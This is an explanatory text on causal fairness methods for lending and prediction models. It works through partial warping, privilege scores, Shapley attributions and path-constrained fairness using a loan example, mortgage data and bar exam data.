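Suppose a bank may consider an applicant's career but may not benefit from any effect of gender on her income, including the part that comes from her career. The *PopResume* rule described earlier requires this if one accepts career and rejects income. The bank should then use her actual career of 1 and her fully corrected income of 12. But she would earn 12 only with a career of 3, so her career would have to be 3 when employers set her pay and 1 when the bank calculates her score.

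There are eight ways to combine her two careers with her four incomes. Partial warping produces the four in which the career that the lender sees is also the career behind the income:

| Income | Career behind it | Consistent profile | Inconsistent profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| 8 | 1 | (1, 8) | (3, 8) |
| 9 | 3 | (3, 9) | (1, 9) |
| 12 | 3 | (3, 12) | (1, 12) |

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a feature like career in the last column a "recanting witness". The attribute influences such a feature along a path the analyst has chosen, and the feature influences the outcome along both a chosen path and one the analyst has not chosen. The feature therefore has to respond to one value of the attribute along the first of these paths to the outcome and to a different value along the second. They prove that, in general,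 even data from every possible experiment would not be enough to determine the effect along the chosen paths.

The proof compares two models of a feature that is either 0 or 1. Each model has three equally common types of people:

| Type | First model: attribute 0 | First model: attribute 1 | Second model: attribute 0 | Second model: attribute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
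| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, two thirds of people have a feature value of 1 when the attribute is set to 0, and one third do when it is set to 1. No experiment can distinguish the models, because nobody can be in both conditions. Yet changing the attribute changes the feature for everyone in the first model and for only a third of people in the second. An effect with a recanting witness depends on the values a person's feature would take under both settings. In an example Avin and colleagues build on these models, the probability of a positive outcome along the chosen path is 1 under the first model and 5/6 under the second.

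They also use an example about the AIDS drug AZT to show when the problem doesn't arise. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers. A researcher can't exclude the path through antibiotics when estimating AZT's effect on survival, because pneumonia would be a recanting witness. She can exclude the path through painkillers, because that amounts to removing the arrow from AZT to headaches.

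This last step holds generally. If a path-specific effect has no recanting witness, one can always describe it by blocking only arrows that leave the attribute, and experiments can determine it if there are no hidden common causes. Partial warping also removes only such arrows. Its restriction to whole arrows therefore excludes exactly the selections of paths whose effects no experiment could determine, which makes the restriction look less like a defect.

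An analyst can still calculate the profile (1, 12) by warping income fully and restoring the recorded career. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models are an exception to their result, and in the loan example the average score for this profile is the same whatever we assume about career ranks. Other results, such as the approval rate, depend on that assumption. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 10. If we ignore differences in age and the noise in the score, 24 percent of women would get a loan with such profiles, assuming they would keep their career ranks as men. If the ranks were reversed, so that the women with the best careers would have had the worst careers as men, 17 percent would.

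No data could show which assumption is right. For the four consistent profiles, both assumptions give the same mix of careers and incomes for the group, as long as the noise terms are independent, although individual women's values differ. A regulator who wants to know how many women a policy would help can therefore put more trust in those four profiles.

### Whether existing programs can do it

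Bothmann and colleagues say that warping methods can't yet perform partial warping "out-of-the-box", and they see this as a task for the methods' developers. Their own experiments use only graphs that don't require it. In their mortgage data, race can influence the loan amount, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and whether the loan is for buying a home. The graph has no arrows between these three features, because such arrows would require partial warping. But people generally borrow more to buy a home than to renovate one, so the purpose of a loan very probably affects its amount. Without that arrow, some of the effect that race has on the amount through the purpose is counted as a separate effect.

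The program fairadapt comes close, because it lets the user declare resolving variables. In the algorithm that Plečko and Meinshausen describe, these keep their recorded values, and the program adapts every other feature that descends from the attribute to the reference group. For the woman in the example, this gives:

| Resolving variables | Career | Income | What the correction removes |
|---|---|---|---|
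| none | 3 | 12 | both arrows |
| career | 1 | 8 | the pay arrow |
| income | 3 | 5 | only the path from career straight to the score |
| career and income | 1 | 5 | nothing |

Declaring career as a resolving variable produces one of the two partially warped incomes. No choice of resolving variables produces the 9, because the program always takes an adapted income from the men's distribution. Declaring income as resolving gives the profile (3, 5), in which career is a recanting witness. The calculation itself is straightforward, so nothing in it would trigger a warning to the user about this.

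An analyst could in principle get the 9 with a second pass in the opposite direction. She would treat (3, 12) as a man's record, declare career as resolving and make women the reference group. An income of 12 exceeds 84 percent of incomes among men with a career of 3, and the income at the same percentile among women with that career is 9. Both passes would have to use distributions estimated from the original data. For features with only a few categories, each pass would also add its own random draws. Version 1.0.0 of fairadapt, still the listed release in June 2026, dates from September 2024, before Bothmann and colleagues introduced the term.

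Sequential transport has a more suitable structure because its formula already has separate places for the recorded and the corrected causes. Entering her recorded career in both places gives 8. To get 9, a programmer would only have to let the second lookup use the person's own group.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues do describe a "partially transported" profile, but it is something else. To divide the indirect effect among the mediators, they correct the mediators one after another and leave the later ones at their recorded values. After correcting career, the woman's profile is therefore (3, 5), although a better career would have raised her income to 9. The difference affects who or what gets the blame:

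| Method | Points for career | Points for income |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting mediators one after another | 2 | 7 |
| Removing arrows with partial warping | 6 | 3 |

Both methods' figures add up to the nine indirect points. The first method assigns the four points that pass through career and then income to income, because income changes last. The second assigns them to career, because gender affects career first. For a government that wants to know what it would achieve by ending the pressure on girls to choose certain careers, the relevant figure is the second method's six points for career, because the first method's two would make the policy look much less useful than it is.

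In the same March 2026 paper, Fernandes Machado and colleagues mention a possible extension to path-specific effects, with transport along only some of the pathways. No published program appears to offer partial warping as a built-in option yet. For numerical features, little extra work is needed, and anyone who can fit separate income models for women and men can already calculate all four versions.

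### Partial repair

Partially warped features differ from partially repaired features, which come from an older method. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues proposed "repairing" a feature by moving each group's values towards a common distribution, so that nobody could tell from the feature which group a person belongs to. A partial repair moves the values only part of the way. The user chooses how far, from 0 (no change) to 1 (equal distributions), and can so trade some fairness for accuracy.

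The method doesn't use a causal graph. In the loan example, men earn eight units more than women on average. If incomes are equally spread out in both groups and the common distribution lies halfway between them, a full repair raises every woman's income by four units and lowers every man's by four. A half repair makes half that change, so the example woman's income goes from 5 to 7. Those two units combine all the sources of the eight-unit gap, including age, which accounts for one unit of the gap and which gender does not cause.

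The full repair happens to give her an income of 9, the same as removing the career arrow. Employers still underpay her in the partially warped case, but we can't tell from the repaired income whether they do.

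## Privilege scores: attributing a disparity to its causes

Bothmann and colleagues needed partially warped incomes to explain a number they call the privilege score. It is a person's probability of a good outcome in the real world minus the same person's probability in the fair world:

δ = π(x) − ψ(x_F)

Here x stands for the person's recorded features and x_F for the features they would have in the fair world. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the protected attribute has lowered the person's chances. In practice, analysts estimate it from warped data:

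δ̂ = π̂(x) − φ̂(x̃)

The model π̂ is trained on the real records and φ̂ on the warped ones. For Amina, π̂ predicts 0.30 and φ̂ predicts 0.97, so her privilege score is 0.30 − 0.97 = −0.67.

The loan example uses points instead of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The woman with a career of 1 and an income of 5 scores 6 in the real world and 19 in the fair world, so her privilege score is −13. The three spurious points for age don't affect her privilege score, because her age is the same in both worlds.

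Bothmann and colleagues imagine several uses for the score. In one, a law school admits a rejected applicant because her score is below the school's threshold. In another, a regulator blocks a bank's system because a fictitious law requires the scores of protected groups to centre on zero, and those of Black women don't. Any such rule would have to specify the reference group. If women are the reference group in the loan example, the woman's real record is also her fair-world record. Her score is then 0 and a man's is 13, so the lender would pass the regulator's test for women without changing anything, even though the difference between the groups is 13 points whichever group is the reference.

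### Changing the features, then the model

Going from the real prediction to the warped-world prediction changes both the features and the model. Bothmann and colleagues separate the two changes:

δ̂ = [π̂(x) − π̂(x̃)] + [π̂(x̃) − φ̂(x̃)]

The left bracket is the feature part, which keeps the real-world model and replaces the recorded features with warped ones. The right bracket is the intercept, which keeps the warped features and replaces the model. For the woman in the loan example, with a real-world model that knows the equation for the score, the steps are:

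| Model | Career and income | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | recorded (1, 5) | 6 |
| Real world | warped (3, 12) | 15 |
| Warped world | warped (3, 12) | 19 |

The feature part is −9 and the intercept is −4. These are the indirect and direct effects of gender with the sign reversed, because the equations are additive.

Bothmann and colleagues advise against changing the model first because warping narrows the range of the features. The warped data contain few careers as poor as those of the worst-off women in the real data, so a model trained on the warped data may predict badly for the recorded features.

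They also divide the intercept into a global and an individual part. The global intercept is the average difference between the two models' predictions for the recorded features in the training data, and the individual intercept is the rest of a given person's intercept. In the loan example, the models' predictions differ by four points for every woman and are the same for every man. If half the applicants are women, the global intercept is −2 and the woman's individual intercept is also −2. If only a tenth are women, the figures are −0.4 and −3.6, although the lender treats her the same. It is therefore safer to add the two parts before comparing data sets.

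### One contribution per arrow

The feature part of −9 combines the effects of the career arrow and the pay arrow. To divide it, Bothmann and colleagues use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The players here are the arrows that lead from the protected attribute to the features. If S is a set of arrows and x_S the person's features after the analyst has removed exactly those arrows, the value of the set is

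v(S) = π̂(x) − π̂(x_S)

The contribution of arrow j is the average change it makes when the analyst removes the arrows one at a time, over all possible orders:

γ_j = (1/k!) Σ [π̂(x_S) − π̂(x_S∪{j})]

The k arrows can be ordered in k! ways, and in each order S contains the arrows that come before j. The arrow from the attribute to the outcome is not a player, because the lender doesn't warp a new applicant's outcome. That arrow's effect goes into the intercept.

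The four versions of the woman's income supply the profiles needed for the calculation. The table shows them with two possible lending models, one that adds career and income and one that multiplies them:

| Arrows removed | Career | Income | Model that adds | Model that multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| pay | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| career | 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| both | 3 | 12 | 15 | 36 |

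When the model adds, the career arrow contributes −6 and the pay arrow −3 in either order. When it multiplies, the order matters:

| Order of removal | Career arrow | Pay arrow | Feature part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career first | 5 − 27 = −22 | 27 − 36 = −9 | −31 |
| Pay first | 8 − 36 = −28 | 5 − 8 = −3 | −31 |
| Average | −25 | −6 | −31 |

The contributions always sum to the feature part. Within any order, each step starts from the prediction where the previous step ended, so the predictions in between cancel and only π̂(x) − π̂(x̃) is left. Every order gives this total, so their average does too. Bothmann and colleagues add a second proof that runs over sets of arrows instead of orders. It relies on the equation t!(k − t)! = k!, which is wrong (with t = 1 and k = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2), but the result holds without it.

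Removing each arrow only once, on its own, can miss its contribution. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives the example of a function that equals 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so both would get zero credit, even though switching off both changes the result to 0. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which they can be switched off gives each half the credit. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) applies the same averaging to direct, indirect and spurious effects. For the lender who gives one point only to men in well-paid careers, it would split the point equally between the direct and indirect effects.

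Averaging over orders divides responsibility for a disparity among its causes, but the average can be a poor prediction of what removing one cause would achieve. Bothmann and colleagues suggest that a group's average contribution shows how much a policy against one source of discrimination would reduce the disparity. But in the multiplicative model, ending unequal pay would gain the woman 3 points if the norms behind career choice persist and 9 if they have already gone. The Shapley value assigns the pay arrow 6 points, the average of the two, which she would not gain in either case.

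One might also object to counting every order equally. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* that ordinary Shapley values treat contributors as interchangeable, which can be a problem if features have a causal order. They propose allowing only orders consistent with given constraints. This makes sense for features, since career comes before income, but it is less compelling for arrows, because a society could end unequal pay before or after changing its norms about careers.

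### Amina's contributions

In Bothmann and colleagues' invented data, Amina is 22 and has neither a degree in science or technology nor a leadership role. Warping changes her degree value from 0 to 0.6 and her role value from 0 to 0.2. Neither feature influences the other in the example's causal graph, so the calculation needs no partially warped features.

| Step | Contribution | Prediction afterwards |
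|---|---|---|
| Recorded features, real-world model | | 0.30 |
| Warping the degree | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Warping the leadership role | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| Changing to the warped-world model | −0.30 | 0.97 |

Strictly, −0.25 and −0.12 are averages over both orders, so the prediction of 0.55 between them is only a running total.

Bootstrapping provides the confidence intervals. An analyst repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, repeats the warping, retrains both models and recalculates Amina's figures. The 95 percent interval for her privilege score runs from −0.90 to −0.55. The interval for the leadership role includes zero, so neither side could rely on that contribution. The intervals for the degree and the intercept exclude zero. The intercept is the remaining effect of gender, which Amina cites against the bank.

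The bank can rightly reply that the intercept includes more than direct discrimination. Suppose the lender in the loan example has no record of income. Its real-world model then predicts 3 for the woman's actual career and 9 for her warped career, while the warped-world model predicts 16. The career arrow still contributes −6, but the intercept is now −7. Four of those points come from the lender's preference for men and three from employers who underpaid her, but the lender can't separate the two using its records.

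An intercept near zero doesn't rule out direct discrimination either. The intercept of −4 appears only because the real-world model uses gender. If the lender deletes the gender column and retrains the model, the applicant's warped features still indicate a man. With the noise assumed earlier and equal numbers of women and men of her age, a career of 3 together with an income of 12 is about 245 times as common among the men. A well-fitted model would predict almost 19 for this profile, about the same as the warped-world model, so the intercept would nearly vanish. Much of the lender's preference would then appear in the contributions of career and income. An auditor who wants to find direct discrimination in past decisions should therefore include the protected attribute in the real-world model.

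### Features, arrows or paths as players

Most software for explaining predictions calculates Shapley values for features. Bothmann and colleagues describe how to apply these to a privilege score. The analyst subtracts a feature's Shapley value in the warped-world model from its Shapley value in the real-world model. Each value measures how far the feature moves the person's prediction from the average prediction in that world.

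The results for the woman in the loan example look very different from the contributions of the arrows. If half the applicants are women and the model adds, they are:

| Part of the privilege score | Ordinary Shapley values | Contributions by arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Career | −1 | −6 |
| Income | −3.5 | −3 |
| Gender | −2 | not separate |
| Difference between the worlds' averages | −6.5 | not separate |
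| Intercept | not separate | −4 |
| Total | −13 | −13 |

Ordinary Shapley values attribute so little to her career because it is average in the real world and only one unit above average in the warped world. They compare her with other applicants in each world, which helps explain where she ranks but doesn't show what she lost because gender influenced her career.

The Shapley value of the protected attribute is an even less reliable guide. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the protected feature is the square of another feature, and the model uses only that other feature. The protected feature has a Shapley value of zero, yet the predictions still depend on it. Similarly, if a lender deletes gender from its model, gender has a Shapley value of zero, however much career and income reveal about it.

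Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, make whole paths the players. They divide the disparity between groups instead of one person's score, and they include paths through confounders so that the parts can sum to the whole disparity. One of their data sets comes from a US health survey of 14,704 people. Their model predicts whether someone will survive for 15 years, and they attribute the gap between white and non-white people. Economic status affects the prediction both directly and through the sedimentation rate, a blood measurement:

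| Method | Economic status | Sedimentation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.0318 | 0.0099 |
| Shapley values restricted to the causal order | 0.0355 | 0.0061 |
| Paths | 0.0324 directly, 0.0031 through sedimentation rate | 0.0060 |

Ordinary Shapley values attribute differences that begin in economic status to the sedimentation rate. The restricted version attributes most of them to economic status instead, and the path method lists them separately. Removing arrows would combine the two paths that start with economic status, giving a total of about 0.0355 if their effects can be added.

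The path method gives the most detail but needs the strongest assumptions, because separating two paths that start with the same arrow creates a recanting witness, like career in the loan example. Pan and colleagues can calculate the effects in such cases by estimating an equation for each feature and assuming that the error terms are independent.

### A simulation with known privilege scores

Bothmann and colleagues tested their estimates on 50 simulated data sets of 1,000 credit applicants each. They used the same graph as in the earlier credit simulation and again generated the fair world, so they knew the true scores and contributions. With the correct graph, the average errors were close to zero. The table also shows how often the intervals contained the true value, which should have been 90 percent of the time:

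| Quantity | Bias, residual-based | Coverage, residual-based | Bias, fairadapt | Coverage, fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege score | 0.002 | 96.9% | −0.001 | 97.7% |
| Contribution through credit amount | −0.001 | 95.8% | −0.003 | 95.3% |
| Contribution through savings | 0.003 | 86.6% | 0.002 | 92.3% |
| Global intercept | 0.002 | 97.3% | −0.001 | 100% |
| Individual intercept | −0.002 | 98.4% | 0.000 | 98.3% |

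Most of the intervals are wider than they need to be. The exceptions are the intervals for the contribution through savings under residual-based warping, which miss the true value somewhat too often.

Individual scores can be imprecise even when the average error is small, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The mean squared error of the privilege score was about 0.012, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 for one person, and the average interval was 0.29 wide. An error of 0.11 is small compared with a score of −0.67 but about as large as a score of −0.1. The simulation does not show how accurate the contributions are when they require partially warped features.

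### Mortgages in Louisiana

For a real application, Bothmann and colleagues used the records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Their Louisiana data for 2022 contain 73,790 applications, and they report results for a test set of 14,758, a fifth of the total. Race is the protected attribute, with white applicants as the reference group. The averages for non-white applicants were:

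| Part | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | −0.033 | −0.046 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Purpose of the loan | −0.024 | −0.003 |
| Global intercept | −0.082 | −0.058 |
| Individual intercept | −0.101 | −0.119 |
| Privilege score | −0.249 | −0.243 |

The average privilege score adds little to a plain comparison of the two groups. In the full data, 47 percent of non-white and 71 percent of white applicants got their loans, a gap of 24 percentage points. In Wisconsin the average score was −0.102 and the gap was 10 points, and in New York County they were −0.039 and 4 points. The method is useful mainly because it splits the score by cause. In Louisiana, the individual intercept is the largest part, and the two intercepts together account for nearly three quarters of the score.

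Bothmann and colleagues say this could reflect either direct discrimination or features missing from the data. In their discussion they favour missing features, and other research supports them. Their graph omits the applicant's credit score, which is an obvious candidate. Ky and Lim (2022), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, could control for it because they used a confidential version of the same records. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, also used confidential data and found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial disparities in denials. Unobserved risk factors explained at least part of the remaining gap of one or two percentage points.

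Tenev (2024), by contrast, finds that disparities in approval across nearly all US mortgage applications shrink after accounting for creditworthiness but remain economically meaningful. Even an omitted factor as closely tied to race and approval as the credit score could not explain the remaining disparities. The two studies disagree about how much discrimination by lenders remains, but both suggest that creditworthiness explains a good part of the raw gap. Neither studies Louisiana on its own, so the split between creditworthiness and discrimination could differ there.

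If race influences credit scores, adding them to the graph would leave the privilege score roughly the same. Some points would move from the intercept to a new arrow, but the fair world removes that arrow too. Responsibility for those points would appear to shift from the lender to the institutions that shaped the applicant's credit history.

The individual scores in Louisiana are less trustworthy than the averages. Under residual-based warping, the six lowest scores all belong to non-white women with identical records, each asking for $85,000 to buy a home. Their predicted chance of getting the loan is 0.18 in the real world and 1.00 in the warped world. The 1.00 is hard to believe, because lenders also turned down many white applicants. Warping changed the women's value for "home purchase" from 1 to 0.24, and the model had no white applicants with such a fraction to learn from. In New York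 County, warping even produced a loan amount of about −$85,000.

Fairadapt avoids fractional values for yes-or-no features, and its lowest score in Louisiana is −0.61, compared with −0.82 under residual-based warping. The six applicants who appear most privileged under fairadapt are all non-white women, while the top six under residual-based warping include none. Each of these women asked for a $5,000 loan, and their predicted chance of getting it falls from 0.70 to 0.46 after warping.

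### Black students and the bar exam

The law school data cover 22,407 US law students, 1,343 of them Black. About 78 percent of the Black students passed the bar exam, compared with 96 percent of the others. The mediators are college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The average privilege score of Black students was −0.149, and this time the intercepts were small:

| Part | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
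|---|---|---|
| College grades | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| LSAT | −0.111 | −0.115 |
| Global intercept | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Individual intercept | −0.010 | −0.018 |
| Privilege score | −0.149 | −0.159 |

The methods agree better here than in the mortgage data, perhaps because both mediators are numeric. Residual-based warping raises the LSAT score of the student with its lowest privilege score from 21 to 29 and the student's grades from 2.0 to 2.2. These changes lift the predicted chance of passing from 0.32 to 0.90. Fairadapt raises the same student's chance from 0.34 to 0.94.

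Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. This follows only if the skills behind the LSAT gap also help students to pass the bar. LSAT scores may largely reflect the quality of earlier schooling. Coaching that raised scores without improving those skills would close the LSAT gap without closing the gap in bar results. The data also include only people who got into law school, and admission depends on the LSAT.

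The graph has no arrow from college grades to the LSAT. Students who learn more in college probably do better on the test, so it would be reasonable to add an arrow between the two, or arrows to both from a common cause such as teaching quality. With an arrow from grades to the LSAT, the analysis would have to use partially warped LSAT scores, and it would attribute part of the −0.111 to the arrow from race to grades.

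If the effects roughly add, the two arrows become equally important when about 40 percent of the LSAT contribution runs through grades, since −0.022 − 0.4 × 0.111 and −0.6 × 0.111 are both about −0.067. The direct arrow to the LSAT remains larger below that share, but above it the conclusion changes, and the same records would suggest that policymakers should start with what happens to Black students in college or earlier.

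## Correcting only selected paths

Partial warping changes the features before the lender trains its model, while other methods remove selected effects during training or at prediction time. To compare them, suppose a regulator lets the lender in the loan example use effects of gender that come through career choice, but not those that come from unequal pay or the lender's own preference for men. The unfair paths are then gender → score (four points) and gender → income → score (three points).

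Partial warping would remove the pay arrow and the arrow from gender to the score. The woman with a career of 1 and an income of 5 would get an income of 8 and a score of 4 + 1 + 8 = 13.

### Constraining the model during training

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, build the restriction into the fitting of the model. The analyst supplies data, a causal graph, a list of unfair paths and two limits. An estimator g measures the attribute's effect along the unfair paths, and the program solves this problem:

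α̂ = arg max L(D; α), subject to ε_l ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_u

Here α stands for the model's coefficients, and the likelihood L measures how well they fit the data D. The program looks for the best fit among models whose unfair effect lies between the limits ε_l and ε_u. Nabi and Shpitser call the result a "fair world". Of the distributions that meet the constraint, it is the closest to the real data. Unlike the FiND world, it doesn't specify what any particular woman would have earned.

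The constraint applies to the combined effect of the unfair paths, which is seven points in the loan example. A model could meet it by leaving unequal pay as it is and changing the lender's term from 4A to −3A, so that the two effects cancel. Partial warping avoids this by removing each arrow separately. An analyst who uses constraints could also avoid it by setting one for each path.

New applicants cause a further difficulty, which *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses. The constrained model describes a fair world, but applicants come from the real one, and the woman's recorded income of 5 still reflects unequal pay. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over all the features whose equations the constraint may have changed. In the loan example those are career and income, so every woman of the same age gets the same prediction, whatever she earns. Nabi and Shpitser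 consider some loss of information unavoidable, because a prediction that used all the information as effectively as possible would be discriminatory.

They tested the method on two data sets and measured the unfair effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. In both cases they constrained it to lie between 0.95 and 1.05:

| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | reoffending | high income |
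| Unfair paths | direct effect of race | direct effect of gender, and paths through marital status |
| Odds ratio before | 1.3 | 3.16 |
| Accuracy without the constraint | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the constraint | 66.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy after deleting the attribute | 64.0% | 82% |

Accuracy falls slightly on COMPAS but severely on Adult, because the constrained Adult model predicts from gender, age and nationality and averages over education, occupation and working hours. About 76 percent of people in the Adult data have a low income, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate.

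The constraint can also fail without the analyst noticing. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong equation for the outcome. The program's estimate of the effect was within 0.5 of zero, but a more robust estimator still gave 3.07. They recommend estimators that are valid even when the outcome equation is wrong, although these still need correct models of other variables.

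### An exact formula for the adjustment

A later paper replaces the search for coefficients with a formula. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, prove that if accuracy means a low mean squared error, the most accurate prediction with no unfair effect is

ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ · D(z) / E[D(Z)²]

where ψ(z) is the ordinary prediction for a person with record z, which includes gender, and Θ is the size of the unfair effect. D(z) measures how strongly a change in the predictions for such people would alter that effect. The formula uses the applicant's whole record, and its adjustments average zero over the population.

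If only the direct effect is unfair, D is the same for all women of the same age. For a man of that age, D depends on how common his record is among women compared with men, so men whose records are typical of women get the largest cuts. Nabi and Benkeser warn that certain groups may bear most of the correction if few men and women have similar records.

The loan example shows how extreme this can be. With the noise assumed earlier and equal numbers of women and men, all of the same age, Θ is 4 and E[D²] is about 299:

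| Applicant | Career | Income | Ordinary prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example woman | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6.03 |
| A man with the same record | 1 | 5 | 10 | 9.98 |
| A man with a very poor record | −2 | −7 | −5 | −53 |

The average direct effect is now zero, yet the woman still scores almost four points less than a man with the same record. The formula meets the constraint mainly by sharply lowering the scores of men with very poor records. Fewer than one man in 30,000 has a career as low as −2. Partial warping would instead raise every woman's past score by four points.

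This example is more extreme than the cases Nabi and Benkeser's guarantees cover, because their results for estimates from data require D to stay below some limit. They suggest that constraints within groups of similar people may sometimes be fairer than a single constraint on the average.

They tested the formula on simulated data, with 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 1,600 people. The original unfair effect was about 0.96. With correct models, the remaining effect approached zero as the samples grew. With a wrong outcome model, the predictions became less accurate, but two of the four methods for estimating the unfair effect still removed it in large samples.

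### Correcting each applicant's features

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that Nabi and Shpitser's original method discards fair information about applicants along with the unfair information. In the example, the woman's income reflects unequal pay, but it also shows that she earns three units more than similar women. Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps those three units.

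The analyst supplies a graph, data for estimating its equations, the unfair paths and a reference value for the attribute. For each applicant, the method calculates a counterfactual in the usual three steps, except that it sets the attribute to the reference value only where an unfair arrow enters an equation and keeps her actual value elsewhere. It then predicts the outcome from the corrected features.

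With men as the reference group, the woman's income becomes 8 if only the pay arrow is unfair and 9 if only the career arrow is. These equal her two partially warped incomes because both methods use the same equations and noise terms. Under the regulator's rule, her corrected score is 4·1 + 1 + 8 = 13, the same as with partial warping. Chiappa and Gillam define fairness in terms of paths, but their correction acts on arrows leaving the attribute, so, like partial warping, it cannot separate two paths that begin with the same arrow.

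The two methods agree here because the noise is added and has the same spread for women and men. If men's incomes varied twice as much around their average, matching by rank would give her 11 when correcting only for unequal pay. Adding her old noise term would still give 8, unless the equation let the effect of the noise depend on gender. Using an equation can also hide a lack of data, because it returns an income of 9 even if no woman in the records has a career of 3.

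For more complex relationships, Chiappa and Gillam use deep learning to approximate the noise terms. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests training an ordinary prediction model directly on the fair quantities the analyst inferred. Under the regulator's rule, these would be the woman's career, her age and the noise term of her income.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, argue that the reference value is arbitrary and reduces accuracy, so they average over the attribute's distribution instead. If half the applicants are men, the woman's income becomes 6.5 instead of 8 and her score 9.5 instead of 13. They prove that in linear models, averaging never gives a higher mean squared error against past outcomes than using a reference value. In the example, the error is 12.25 lower.

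That advantage is limited because, as with the earlier choices of reference group, everyone's score shifts equally and the ranking stays the same. The past scores also contain the discrimination the lender is trying to remove, so being closer to them is not necessarily better.

### Removing only the direct effect

A lender might accept all of an applicant's features and want to remove only its own preference for men. Nabi and Shpitser point out that deleting the gender column from a linear regression is the same as constraining gender's direct effect to zero.

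But, as with unawareness in general, the retrained model can partly rebuild that preference from other features. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, which they define as a new model changing the influence of a feature associated with the attribute, compared with its influence in a decision process free of direct and indirect discrimination. In their example, lending clerks set interest rates according to salary and race. A model trained on these rates without race as an input uses zip codes, which the clerks had ignored, and so reproduces redlining.

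The same happens in the loan example. With equal numbers of women and men of the same age, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Points per unit of career | Points per unit of income | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores, including the preference for men | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Trained without gender | 1.59 | 1.15 | 11.2 |
| Trained with gender, then averaged over it | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Career and income account for nine points of the gap at their original weights. Deleting gender leaves a gap of 11.2 points, so 2.2 of the lender's four points return through the other features.

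The last row is Grabowicz and colleagues' remedy. They train the model with the protected attribute, calculate each applicant's prediction under every value of the attribute, and average these predictions using the values' shares in the population:

ŷ(x) = Σ ŷ(x, a) · P(a)

In the loan example, the term 4A becomes 2 for everyone, and the weights of career and income don't change. The lender needs people's gender for training but not for new applicants. Partial warping gives the same weights by adding four points to women's past scores before training a model without gender. The warped scores then contain no preference for men that the model could reproduce from other features.

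Grabowicz and colleagues found that methods designed for fairness can also induce discrimination. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on one feature and chance. As they strengthened the association between a second, irrelevant feature and the protected attribute, methods that constrain differences between groups began to use the irrelevant feature. This let the methods make more use of the relevant feature while still meeting their fairness constraints.

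They then tested the methods on the COMPAS, German Credit and Adult data sets. For COMPAS, they removed 500 records of African-American defendants who had not reoffended, to make the bias clearer. On all three, their own method eliminated the influence of the protected attribute and kept the influence of the two features most associated with it close to what it was in an ordinary model. Most of the other fairness methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of those two features.

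A change in influence is not always unjust. One of the two features in COMPAS was the number of prior offences, which may partly reflect biased policing. Someone who considers that number unfair would want a model to rely on it less. Grabowicz and colleagues agree that an analyst must first correct unfairly influenced features, which takes causal knowledge that their basic method does not require. In Adult, one of the features was being a husband, which nearly reveals gender by itself. Keeping its influence may preserve much of the discrimination the method is supposed to remove.

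*Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization* (Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, 2020) instead adds a penalty during training. The method first estimates each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to one of the groups given the person's other features. It then estimates the direct effect by comparing people from the two groups who have similar scores. At each training step, it penalises any remaining difference between the groups' predictions at the same propensity score. It also penalises predictions that depend too strongly on the score, which discourages the model from rebuilding the attribute.

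In simulated data with 100,000 records, the penalty pushed the weights of irrelevant features associated with the attribute towards zero. The results for real data with boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small trees, were:

| Data | Protected attribute | Performance | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | accuracy from 0.85 to 0.83 | from 0.10 to 0.06 |
| Credit risk, 71,809 records | age over or under 50 | precision from 0.96 to 0.89 | from 0.28 to 0.09 |

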